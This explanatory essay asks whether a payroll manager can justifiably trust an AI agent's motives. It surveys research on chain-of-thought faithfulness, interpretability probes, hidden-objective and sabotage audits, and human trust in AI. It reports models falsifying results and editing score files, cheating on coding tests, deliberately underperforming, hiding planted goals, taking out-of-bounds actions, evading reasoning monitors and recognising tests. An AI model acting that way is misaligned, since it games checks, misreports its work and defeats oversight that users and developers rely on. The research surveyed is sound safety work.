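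Researchers can't easily compare a model's written reasoning with the process that produced its answer, so they look for signs of a mismatch. One method is to plant a hint. For example, a model might answer B to a multiple-choice question, but switch to C when the prompt mentions that a professor favours C. If it then argues for C without mentioning the professor, it has left out what changed its answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two related findings from 2023. Turpin and colleagues showed that models could use written reasoning to rationalise answers based on superficial cues. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that models could still reach the correct answer, so the models can't always have been relying on what they wrote.

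*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding anything to the prompts to bias the answers. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions, using a different argument for each. For example, it might say yes both when asked whether Ann earned more than Bill and when asked whether Bill earned more than Ann, with a plausible calculation each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

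*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three such reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although the comparison used only one set of multiple-choice questions and one type of hint, an appeal to the user's opinion. The paper also describes research that distinguishes faithful reasoning from reasoning that is useful for monitoring a model. A model can appear faithful but omit a key factor. For example, Joyce's agent might write that it withheld a worker's overtime pay because a signature was missing from the timesheet. That could be true, but the agent might have paid anyway if the worker had been likely to complain.

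These experiments concern what caused an answer, and a hint in a prompt is not really a motive. But they are relevant to motives because a model that leaves out an influence as simple as a professor's opinion might also leave out its own aim.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", according to a safety document quoted by Gizmodo. OpenAI says Astra-class models could evade the systems that monitor their reasoning. It based this largely on tests in which it had told the model to do so, and it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. It also found Astra less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Astra may therefore behave better than Sol, even though its written reasoning reveals less about why it acts as it does.

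Part of the concern is about Astra's looped transformer design, which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reported that several AI safety experts were worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until no human could follow the steps in a model's reasoning.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 often reasoned about how someone would grade its work, but didn't always put this into words. An agent that wants a good grade will usually produce the same payslips as one that wants correct pay, so Joyce would struggle to tell them apart by their payslips, and the text may leave out any thoughts about grades.

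Martin and Mercer point out that people's explanations are fallible too. A person may sincerely believe the sensible reason they give for a decision when something else caused it. A manager can cope with this when the person is a clerk, because she already has a good idea of what clerks tend to want. She has much less knowledge of this kind to rely on when an AI agent's explanation leaves something out.

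### Reading a model's internal activity

If a model doesn't write something down, researchers may still be able to find it in the activity that Lindsey was manipulating. Concepts often correspond to directions in that long list of numbers, much as "north-east" is a direction on a map. Once researchers know a concept's direction, they can measure how strongly the concept is present. They can also strengthen or remove it and see whether the model behaves differently.

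Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a way to do this for every word in a model's vocabulary. They call it the Jacobian lens. For each word, it finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say that word, either now or later. It works like this:

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

word scores = W × norm(J × h)

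h is the list of numbers at some intermediate layer of the network, and h_final is the list at the last layer. The fraction measures how much a small change in h would shift h_final. W is the model's existing table for turning its final list into a score for each word, and "norm" rescales the numbers to suit W. The highest-scoring words roughly describe what the model is ready to produce text about.

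An internal pattern might lead to the word "spider" in one sentence only because of how that sentence is built, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand texts. If a pattern makes "spider" more likely across many texts, it probably represents spiders.

A word on the list might still play no part in the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a test of this. The researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared on the list before the model answered 8, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6, so it had been using the pattern to work out its answer.

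The researchers also applied the lens to records of Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, the model had to find a software bug, failed, and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" as the model changed its plan, and "fake" before the model had written anything about deception. In another case, the model had to improve a system's performance score, and edited the file that contained the score. As it typed the false figures, the lens listed "manipulation". This seems like good evidence of intention, because it distinguishes a model that is falsifying results from one that has misunderstood the task. If Brenda's vendor could apply the lens while the agent was underpaying her night staff, she would have a better idea of whether it was cheating them or had misunderstood the overtime rules.

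But the words that the lens lists don't by themselves identify a motive. "Fake" also topped the list when an earlier model, Opus 4.5, was reading search results that an auditor had fabricated. Opus 4.5 had apparently recognised somebody else's deception, whereas Opus 4.6 was planning its own. Chalmers raised this difficulty about concepts and attitudes, and researchers currently resolve it by looking at what the model was doing at the time. The internal evidence therefore still depends on interpreting behaviour.

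The lens also misses things. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word, and its results for roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Much of what a model does never shows up on the list. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in a model that was reading a Spanish passage, the model called the language French but kept writing fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues think a well-practised form of bad behaviour might go undetected by the lens in the same way. If an agent cut a few minutes from every timesheet out of something like habit, "underpay" might never appear on its list.

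Even a model with the right goal can be a poor choice. Anthropic's June document reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it knew these actions were out of bounds. Such a model might want Joyce's staff to have their money by the 25th and knowingly take it from an account it wasn't authorized to use.

Gurnee and colleagues also found a connection between what a model would say about its reasons and what it does. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations without interruptions, which they hadn't directly trained. When they removed the patterns that the training had added, most of the improvement disappeared. Statements of principle can be empty, but in this model they seem to have relied on some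 of the same internal processes as its decisions. A developer could spoil this kind of evidence, though, by training a model until the lens showed reassuring words and then presenting those words as proof of good character.

### Searching for planted motives

All these methods are easier to judge when somebody already knows the system's motives. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective and challenged teams of researchers to discover it. The objective was to satisfy the biases of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The language model learned to believe, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. It might therefore add chocolate to a banana bread recipe, and it learned to conceal that it was satisfying reward models' biases.

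The teams didn't know what they were looking for. The experiment compared black-box access, where investigators can only send a model text and read its replies, with white-box access, where they can also examine its internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective, and contrast this with a later exercise by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

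Gurnee and colleagues later tried their lens on the model that Marks and colleagues had built. When they asked it ordinary questions, such as what 17 times 23 is, the words "reward" and "bias" kept appearing near the top of the lens's list at the start of its answers, although nothing in the arithmetic question has to do with rewards. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the objective, or when they used an older, simpler version of the lens at the same points in the trained model's answers. However, the model had learned both a belief about biases and an aim of satisfying them, and the belief alone could explain the two words. Gurnee and colleagues also knew which words to look for, which the original teams didn't.

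The researchers found something similar in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The words "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared as it began its answers to ordinary coding requests. The researchers could examine the model at several stages of training, and the words already appeared after it had been trained on documents describing such cheating but before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for cheating. At that stage, the words may have reflected the content of those documents more than anything the model was disposed to do. They became more frequent after it learned to cheat for rewards and less frequent after safety training, though they did not disappear.

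Teams of human investigators are expensive, and a team can't be reused once it knows the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents that could uncover a planted goal on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues then turned the exercise into a benchmark of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Their investigator, a smaller Claude model called Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses about each target, and they counted a success if any of them was right.

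The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts using only ordinary conversation, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool. That tool had another model write many different openings for a text, and the target continued them all outside the usual format of a conversation with an assistant. Tools that examined internal activity did worse, and helped only with the easier targets. The investigator often found it easier to find a clue than to work out what it meant. In one case the internal evidence pointed to programming problems, a strong clue that the target cheated on programming tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

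The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the targets. It caught them about half the time on average when they had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then had milder training against confessing. It caught them in only 22.2 per cent of attempts when they had learned from examples of the behaviour and then had more thorough training against confessing. For this second group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which of these targets most resembles a model with a motive that its developers never planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than unplanted ones, because such narrow training changes only a small and readable part of a model.

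Some of the 14 behaviours are also hardly motives. One model gets much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, which is a mannerism that doesn't imply the model is trying to achieve anything. A model that secretly wants its users to become attached to it is a better test of what Joyce wants to know.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag two harmless ones. Including harmless models is useful because an auditor could catch every saboteur by flagging every model. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, so the result supports only the modest claim that auditing can catch an overt saboteur.

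New behaviour can still change a developer's mind after all this testing. Anthropic can examine its own models far more closely than any payroll manager can, but by September 2026 it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It said recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

### Intending, wanting and persisting

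Joyce needs to believe that the agent intends to run the payroll, that it aims to pay people correctly, and that it will keep both this intention and this aim. The evidence supports some of these beliefs more strongly than others.

Behaviour provides the most evidence about an agent's intention to act. An agent that has sent the file every month, and tried again whenever the bank's server failed, probably means to send the next one. Its record is evidence about its goal only in cases like the forgotten overtime, where different goals call for different actions. The record is evidence about persistence only in conditions the agent has already met, so twelve weekday payrolls give Joyce little evidence about a Saturday.

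Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" concerns the intention behind a single output the model had just produced. The confessions in AuditBench are closer to evidence about a goal, though training can suppress them. To learn whether a goal will persist, Joyce would need the agent to forecast its own conduct. Lindsey mentions earlier research in which models had some ability to predict their own behaviour. But a forecast made on the 1st about a payroll on the 25th would depend on everything that might happen to the agent in between.

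Written reasoning provides its strongest evidence about what an agent intends to do next. If the agent writes that it will send the file on Friday so that people have their money before the weekend, this is also evidence of its goal, provided that the reasoning is faithful and omits nothing important. Written reasoning reveals little about whether the agent's motives will persist, since the agent will write new reasoning next month and may reason differently.

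Internal activity can reveal a model's intention as the model acts on it, as when "manipulation" appeared while Opus 4.6 was typing false figures. The words that kept appearing in the model with the hidden objective are evidence about what it wanted, or at least about what it believed about rewards. The model that cheated on programming tasks provides rare evidence about whether dispositions persist, because signs of its disposition survived training meant to remove it. This is worrying if a disposition is harmful, but it suggests that a good one might also survive further training.

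Audits mostly look for unwanted goals and habits, but they can sometimes also discover what makes a behaviour start or stop, which matters for persistence. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this in ordinary conversation, but with a tool that had the model write the user's messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model. An audit of Joyce's agent could similarly test whether it treats staff who check their payslips differently from staff who don't. The findings would apply to the version the auditors examined, so Joyce would need to know whether the vendor had replaced it before payday.

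## Do people hold such beliefs about AI, and what would justify them?

An audit helps Joyce only if she can get from its findings to a belief about her agent. "Can" could mean that she is psychologically able to form the belief or that she would be justified in forming it. A gambler may be certain that his horse will win without any good reason, and a mother may know all the evidence against her son and still be unable to believe that he did it. So people might find it easy to believe that an AI system intends to do what they need without being justified in believing it.

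### What people ascribe to AI systems

Many people attribute mental capacities to AI systems, though usually more for thinking than for feeling. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults in the summer of 2024 to rate ChatGPT's mental capacities from 1 to 100. Ratings averaged 59 for ten capacities related to intelligence, such as planning, deciding and reasoning, and 12 for ten related to experience, such as fear, guilt and happiness. When asked how likely ChatGPT was to be conscious, about 43 per cent of participants gave the lowest possible answer, and the rest allowed at least some possibility.

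*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) found a similar pattern for 14 AI systems, which people saw as having low to moderate mental agency and little experience. More surprisingly, people rated the systems' moral agency higher than their mental agency. Someone might therefore believe a payroll agent could wrong the staff while doubting that it can think.

These ascriptions depend partly on things other than the system. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that they depend on how the technology is introduced. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had simulated users chat with AI assistants. Nine of the thirteen user characteristics they varied, including attachment anxiety, made the users ascribe more of a mind to the assistant, while the assistant's social style made almost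 no difference. Because the users were simulated, this is at most a hint about people. But if people are similar, Joyce and Pat could come to different views of the same agent because they themselves differ.

None of this is the willingness belief. Someone who rates ChatGPT at 80 for planning thinks it is able to plan, but may still doubt its motives. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of psychological research, describes evidence closer to the willingness belief. In a study not yet peer-reviewed, people thought AI could have good intentions. They also found it natural to speak of trusting an AI system, but not of trusting the moon or a number.

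People may not believe everything they say about a machine's mind. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users consistently ascribed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they acknowledged didn't have them. They may not have meant this literally, just as people don't when they say that a car doesn't want to start. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) raises the same doubt about people who call a chatbot conscious, who may believe it or may only be endorsing a way of speaking.

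One way to tell whether someone believes an AI has motives is to see what else they expect of it. If Joyce says that her agent "wants" the staff to have their money, but would be astonished to see it send the file early for a Saturday payday, she probably didn't mean "wants" literally.

### Do people trust a machine more if they think it has a mind?

The participants who rated ChatGPT also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice they believed was ChatGPT's and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, and it was right about 62 per cent of the time, about as often as the participants themselves. When the advice differed from their answer, participants switched 58 per cent of the time.

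Colombatto and colleagues found that people who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice more often, and that people who thought it more capable of feeling took it slightly less often. They found strong evidence that people who think an AI system is conscious don't follow its advice more, even though these people said they trusted ChatGPT more in general. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure what people do as well as asking them about trust.

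Their results are correlations, so they don't show that a belief in ChatGPT's intelligence made anyone follow its advice. An adviser also needs little goodwill to answer a question about the population of Colombia. It needs to know the answer, and participants had no obvious reason to suspect it of lying. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a capacity for emotion might matter more in advice about relationships or mental health. Payroll involves other people's money as well as sums, so a trustor has reason to consider more than intelligence.

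Seeming to have a mind could both raise and lower people's trust in an AI system. In *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, Vanneste and Puranam argue that people will think a system more capable, and so trust it more, if it seems more like an agent. But people also expect betrayal to hurt more when the system seems to have chosen to let them down, which could make them trust it less. Giving a payroll agent a name and a friendly voice could therefore make Joyce more or less willing to rely on it. This is a theory, not an experimental result, and because it allows either outcome, a test would have to measure the two effects separately.

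Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, used a trust game, in which one player gives money to a second player, who can gain by returning little of it. The researchers varied whether the second player was a person or an AI agent, and how warm and competent it seemed. A representative sample of 400 US residents trusted the AI agents less than the people, especially when the agents seemed cold. This suggests that apparent goodwill matters more when the trustee could keep the money than when it is saying which country is larger. However, Everett and colleagues warn that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do, which makes the game hard to interpret.

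Performance trust concerns whether an AI system works, while moral trust concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. In a preliminary study of 20 AI systems, performance was more closely connected with overall trust in Google Maps, and morality with overall trust in autonomous killer drones. Nobody seems to have studied this for payroll agents, but in a survey of 48,340 people around the world, respondents were less willing to trust AI used in human resource management than in healthcare.

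People's stated trust and their behaviour often differ. Some say they trust a system but never use it. Others may say they would never trust a machine with a task, such as managing wages, that they have delegated to one for years. In a study of several countries, participants said they trusted AI systems less than people for moral advice, but they changed their judgments by about as much after hearing from either.

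People generally seem able to form beliefs about what an AI system is like and to act on them. According to *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026), trust in chatbots often forms faster and grows stronger than trust in industrial machinery, and is less well matched to actual ability. One reason is that people who find a chatbot fluent tend to assume it has other good qualities too. Joyce is unusual in finding it hard to make up her mind.

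### Trust that would notice a change

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early account of when trust in a machine is justified. They treat trust as a belief that the system will keep to some contract, spoken or unspoken, and call the trust "warranted" when the system's trustworthiness causes it. To check, we can imagine making the system less trustworthy and ask whether the person would trust it less. If Joyce trusts her agent because its screens look professional, she would trust it just as much if its tax calculations became unreliable, so her trust is unwarranted even if the agent is excellent.

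They also propose testing for this by measuring people's trust, handicapping the system, and measuring again. Colombatto and colleagues came close to running this test by accident, because some of their participants received better advice than others. Those with better advice were no more willing to take it. This looks like unwarranted trust, though the participants may have had little chance to find out which advice was right.

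The same check applies to motives. Suppose Joyce's agent aims at correct pay, and overnight its aim changes to avoiding complaints. If she has only ever looked at ordinary payslips, she would go on trusting it, because they would look the same. So her trust in its aim isn't warranted even before the change, when what she believes about the agent is true.

Jacovi and colleagues define a trustworthy system as one that is *capable* of keeping the contract. This definition is too broad, since an agent that steals is also capable of not stealing. Joyce needs a system that is also disposed to keep the contract.

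They describe two sources of warranted trust and illustrate them with a doctor. A patient may trust a doctor because she explains her diagnosis and cites respectable studies, or because she has been right for years and went to a strict medical school. Similarly, a user may trust a machine because it reasons the way she thinks it should, or because it has performed well. In the second case, she is trusting the evaluation, which has to resemble the situations in which she will use the machine. Ideally, only a machine that would keep the contract could pass the evaluation.

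### Competence and alignment

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, divide the question differently. They discuss assistants that, like the payroll agent, plan and carry out a series of actions for their users. They argue that a user's trust in such an assistant is justified if she has good reason to believe that it is competent and that it is aligned with her values and interests.

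Alignment plays the role that willingness plays in Castelfranchi and Falcone's model, but it is a weaker requirement. Manzini and colleagues doubt that AI systems have intentions and accept that trust based on a machine's inner motives may be a mistake. They think the word "trust" still applies because these systems act with some independence and nobody can fully predict them. Joyce can believe that her agent is aligned with her if it has a goal that suits her, in Chalmers's thin sense of "goal", in which even a thermostat has one. This is close to what open delegation required.

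An assistant can be misaligned by accident. In one of their examples, a medical assistant learns from a forum where people without training discuss their illnesses, and gives convincing but unsafe advice. An assistant can also be misaligned with its user while working exactly as its developer wants. A user may think her assistant books the holidays she would like best, when its developer designed it to favour hotels and airlines that pay the developer. A payroll agent could have learned to round hours down from the records of firms that did so, and its vendor would probably be grateful to hear about the problem. It could also, by design, steer the staff's pension savings towards a fund that pays the vendor a commission.

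Competence and alignment need different evidence. Joyce can check the agent's competence by giving it difficult timesheets with known answers. If it gets them right, it is able to do the work. It is harder to test whether the agent will do the work when it has a reason not to.

### What a test is worth

Suppose Joyce has settled on a probability of 0.8 that her agent intends to run the payroll as she asked. The other 0.2 is for an agent that would underpay people when nobody was likely to notice. The vendor puts the agent through a month of obviously invented payrolls, and it passes. If 98 per cent of well-intentioned agents would pass, and 90 per cent of ill-intentioned ones, her new estimate should be:

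0.8 × 0.98 / (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.90) ≈ 0.81

She has learned almost nothing. Then an evaluator tries something harder. In the course of what looks like ordinary work, the agent comes across overtime that the firm owes to a man who has emigrated and forgotten about it. Suppose that 98 per cent of well-intentioned agents would pay him, but only 30 per cent of ill-intentioned ones. If her agent pays, the estimate becomes:

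0.8 × 0.98 / (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.30) ≈ 0.93

Well-intentioned agents do equally well in both tests. The second is better only because more of the bad ones fail it.

To see whether she should delegate, Joyce can put these values into the formula for the degree of trust, keeping 0.95 for opportunity, 0.9 for ability and 0.9 for persistence.

| | Intention | Degree of trust | Above 0.67? |
|---|---|---|---|
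| Before any test | 0.80 | 0.62 | No |
| After the easy test | 0.81 | 0.63 | No |
| After the hard test | 0.93 | 0.71 | Yes |

The threshold of 0.67 assumed that Joyce would gain 10 from a correct payroll and lose 20 from a failed one. If she would lose 100 from a failure, perhaps because the staff would sue, the threshold is 100/110, or about 0.91, and neither test is enough. No test of the agent's intentions could be enough, because even if she were certain that they were good, her degree of trust would be only 0.95 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.9, or about 0.77. She would do better to arrange for a colleague to check the file.

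A failure would change her estimate more than a pass. If the agent failed the easy test, her estimate would drop from 0.8 to 0.44, because well-intentioned agents hardly ever fail it. In the 1980s the psychologists John Skowronski and Donal Carlston found a similar pattern in how people judge one another. Bad behaviour counts for more than good when people judge someone's morals, but good performance counts for more than bad when they judge ability. This makes sense, because even thieves are honest most of the time, so an honest act is weak evidence of good morals, whereas a brilliant game of chess is strong evidence of skill.

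Repeating an easy test may not make up for its weakness. Ten passes would take Joyce's estimate to about 0.90 if they were independent. But an ill-intentioned agent that behaves well because it can see that the payrolls are invented will see this every time, so the nine passes after the first may add no evidence.

Her starting point matters too. When she had no opinion about the agent, she would have said 0.5. From there, even the hard test would raise her belief only to 0.77 and her degree of trust only to 0.59. Two sensible managers with different starting beliefs could therefore see the same result and make different decisions.

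The 30 per cent figure is the hardest to obtain because it describes agents that nobody has identified. Evaluators can estimate it by running the test on models they have trained to misbehave, but Sheshadri and colleagues warned that planted faults may be easier to catch.

### Why ability can weaken the evidence

If a manager knows that her clerk is clever, his clean record should reassure her less about his honesty. A clumsy embezzler would get caught in his first month, but a clever one would notice which accounts the auditors look at and take money from the others.

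An ill-intentioned agent fails the overtime test if it doesn't realise that someone may be watching, or can't work out what a good agent would do. As agents become more able, fewer ill-intentioned ones will fail in these ways, and their pass rate may climb from 30 per cent towards 90. The pass rate of well-intentioned agents can't rise much to compensate, because it is already 98 per cent.

Suppose the vendor releases a new version that is better at tax, and Joyce raises her value for ability from 0.9 to 0.98. If the new version is also so good at spotting tests that 90 per cent of ill-intentioned agents with that skill would pass the overtime test, then a pass raises her estimate of its intention only to 0.81. Her degree of trust is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.81 × 0.9, or about 0.68, compared with 0.71 for the older version. She should therefore trust the new version slightly less, even though it is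 a better bookkeeper.

The new agent's motives may be no worse, but she has weaker evidence about them. She could get better evidence from a test that the agent couldn't recognise or from examining its internal activity. More capable AI systems may also help, since evaluators can use them to design tests.

Most people don't seem to reason like this about chatbots, since participants in Colombatto and colleagues' study readily followed a system they thought intelligent. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) suggests that people may sometimes be more wary, because a system that seems highly competent can make its benefits more noticeable but also its risks, such as loss of human control and large-scale harm.

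### Other people's minds are hidden too

Joyce doesn't need to be certain of the agent's motives. She can't be certain of her clerk's either, and if she may still believe that he means to do the payroll honestly, it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. But she has several kinds of evidence about the clerk that she lacks about the agent.

The clerk has a body and brain much like hers. She knows how it feels to be tempted or ashamed, and what people tend to want when the rent is due. So when he looks uncomfortable about a mistake, she can guess why from her own experience. The agent can write a very good apology, but she can't infer shame from it in the same way.

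Joyce has also known the clerk for years, and she often learned about his character when she wasn't testing him. Perhaps she once overpaid him and he told her, or she heard how he spoke about a colleague who had left. An AI agent can build up a record much faster, because hundreds of firms may be using the same model, and their combined experience would give Joyce more paydays to study than a clerk works in a lifetime. But their staff probably don't record the times it could have cheated and didn't. If the model does have a bad aim, it has that aim at every firm at once, whereas the clerks at different firms are seldom all dishonest at the same time.

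Sanctions also help Joyce. A clerk who steals can lose his job and go to prison, and other employers will hear about it, so even a selfish clerk has a reason to behave. People also punish cheats when they gain nothing by it. In experiments that the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002, participants gave up some of their own money to punish others who hadn't contributed to a common fund. When they could do this, people kept contributing.

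Nobody knows how to punish an AI agent in a way that would matter to it. If an agent minded being switched off, it would have a reason to behave well, but also to hide its mistakes. The sanctions that work are those on the vendor, which can lose customers or be successfully sued.

Manzini and colleagues, following earlier philosophers, use the word "confidence" for reliance on such outside arrangements. A patient who meets her surgeon on the morning of her operation knows nothing about the surgeon's motives, but she knows that hospitals check qualifications and that the law punishes negligence. On this view, people who can't form beliefs about someone's motives should look for guarantees instead of trying to trust. This is sensible advice for Joyce, but somebody has to decide what the guarantees should cover, and that is easier if they know what the agent might try to do.

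In some ways Joyce could have better evidence about the agent than about the clerk. An evaluator can run the same payday a thousand times, changing only the name of the person who is owed money, and can look at the agent's internal activity while it decides. Clerks wouldn't agree to be tested this way. Such evidence may one day be better than what people have about one another. At present, Joyce has good reasons for her 0.8 about a clerk with references, but her 0.8 about the agent is not much more than a guess.

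### Taking someone's word for it

Joyce can't run these tests herself, so she will have to rely on people who can. Jacovi and colleagues count an expert's opinion as one way for a non-expert to gain warranted trust in a machine. They add that whether the expert deserves to be believed is a question about trust between people. Manzini and colleagues treat developers as the other main target of a user's trust. Developers also have to be competent and have the right motives, and users usually know far less than they do about what the product optimises for and which safety checks it has passed.

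A vendor that would praise any agent it sold gives Joyce no evidence by praising this one, so her estimate should stay at 0.8. An independent evaluator can give her evidence, but whether she should then delegate can depend on how much she trusts the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator reports that the agent passed the overtime test, and Joyce thinks a careless evaluator would approve anything. If she is 90 per cent sure that the evaluator really ran the test, the report brings her estimate to about 0.91 and her degree of trust to 0.70, which is still enough to delegate. If she is only 50 per cent sure, the results are 0.86 and 0.66, and she should keep the payroll herself.

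She also has to read what the report says, because an evaluator who looked for signs of sabotage and found none hasn't established that the agent aims at correct pay. Everett and colleagues warn that companies could misuse labels certifying "trustworthy" AI, as some have used environmental labels to make their products look greener than they are.

A manager who relies on an evaluator's report can trust the agent as well as the evaluator, because people often form beliefs about one person on the word of another. When Joyce hired her clerk, she read a letter from his previous employer. She trusted the employer to tell the truth, and because of the letter she trusted the clerk to do the payroll. The evaluator's report can likewise give Joyce a reason to believe something about the agent's aims. That belief would be false if the agent were aiming at something else, even if the evaluator had been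 honest.

If the manager instead has no view about the agent and expects the vendor to correct any mistakes and pay for the damage, she is trusting the vendor and relying on the agent as she might rely on a rented van. Many managers would be content with this. It works less well when the agent does something nobody notices, because the vendor can only correct what somebody has reported.

People don't always separate trust in an AI system from trust in its designer. Vanneste and Puranam expect trust to shift from the designer to the machine as the machine seems more like an agent. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* compares the machine to a puppet, whose strings are harder to notice the livelier it is. *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping, 2024) reports four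 randomised experiments on how trust in a creator carries over to its system. More trust carried over when the creator could steer the system, and less when users could steer it or it acted autonomously.

The participants' caution seems right, because even an honest vendor may be mistaken about an agent that works out its own steps. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) claims that trust in AI is possible only if the people who design, deploy and govern it act with integrity. Their integrity does make it easier to believe what they say. But even if Joyce thought poorly of the company that made an agent, she could get good evidence about the agent from an evaluator she trusts.
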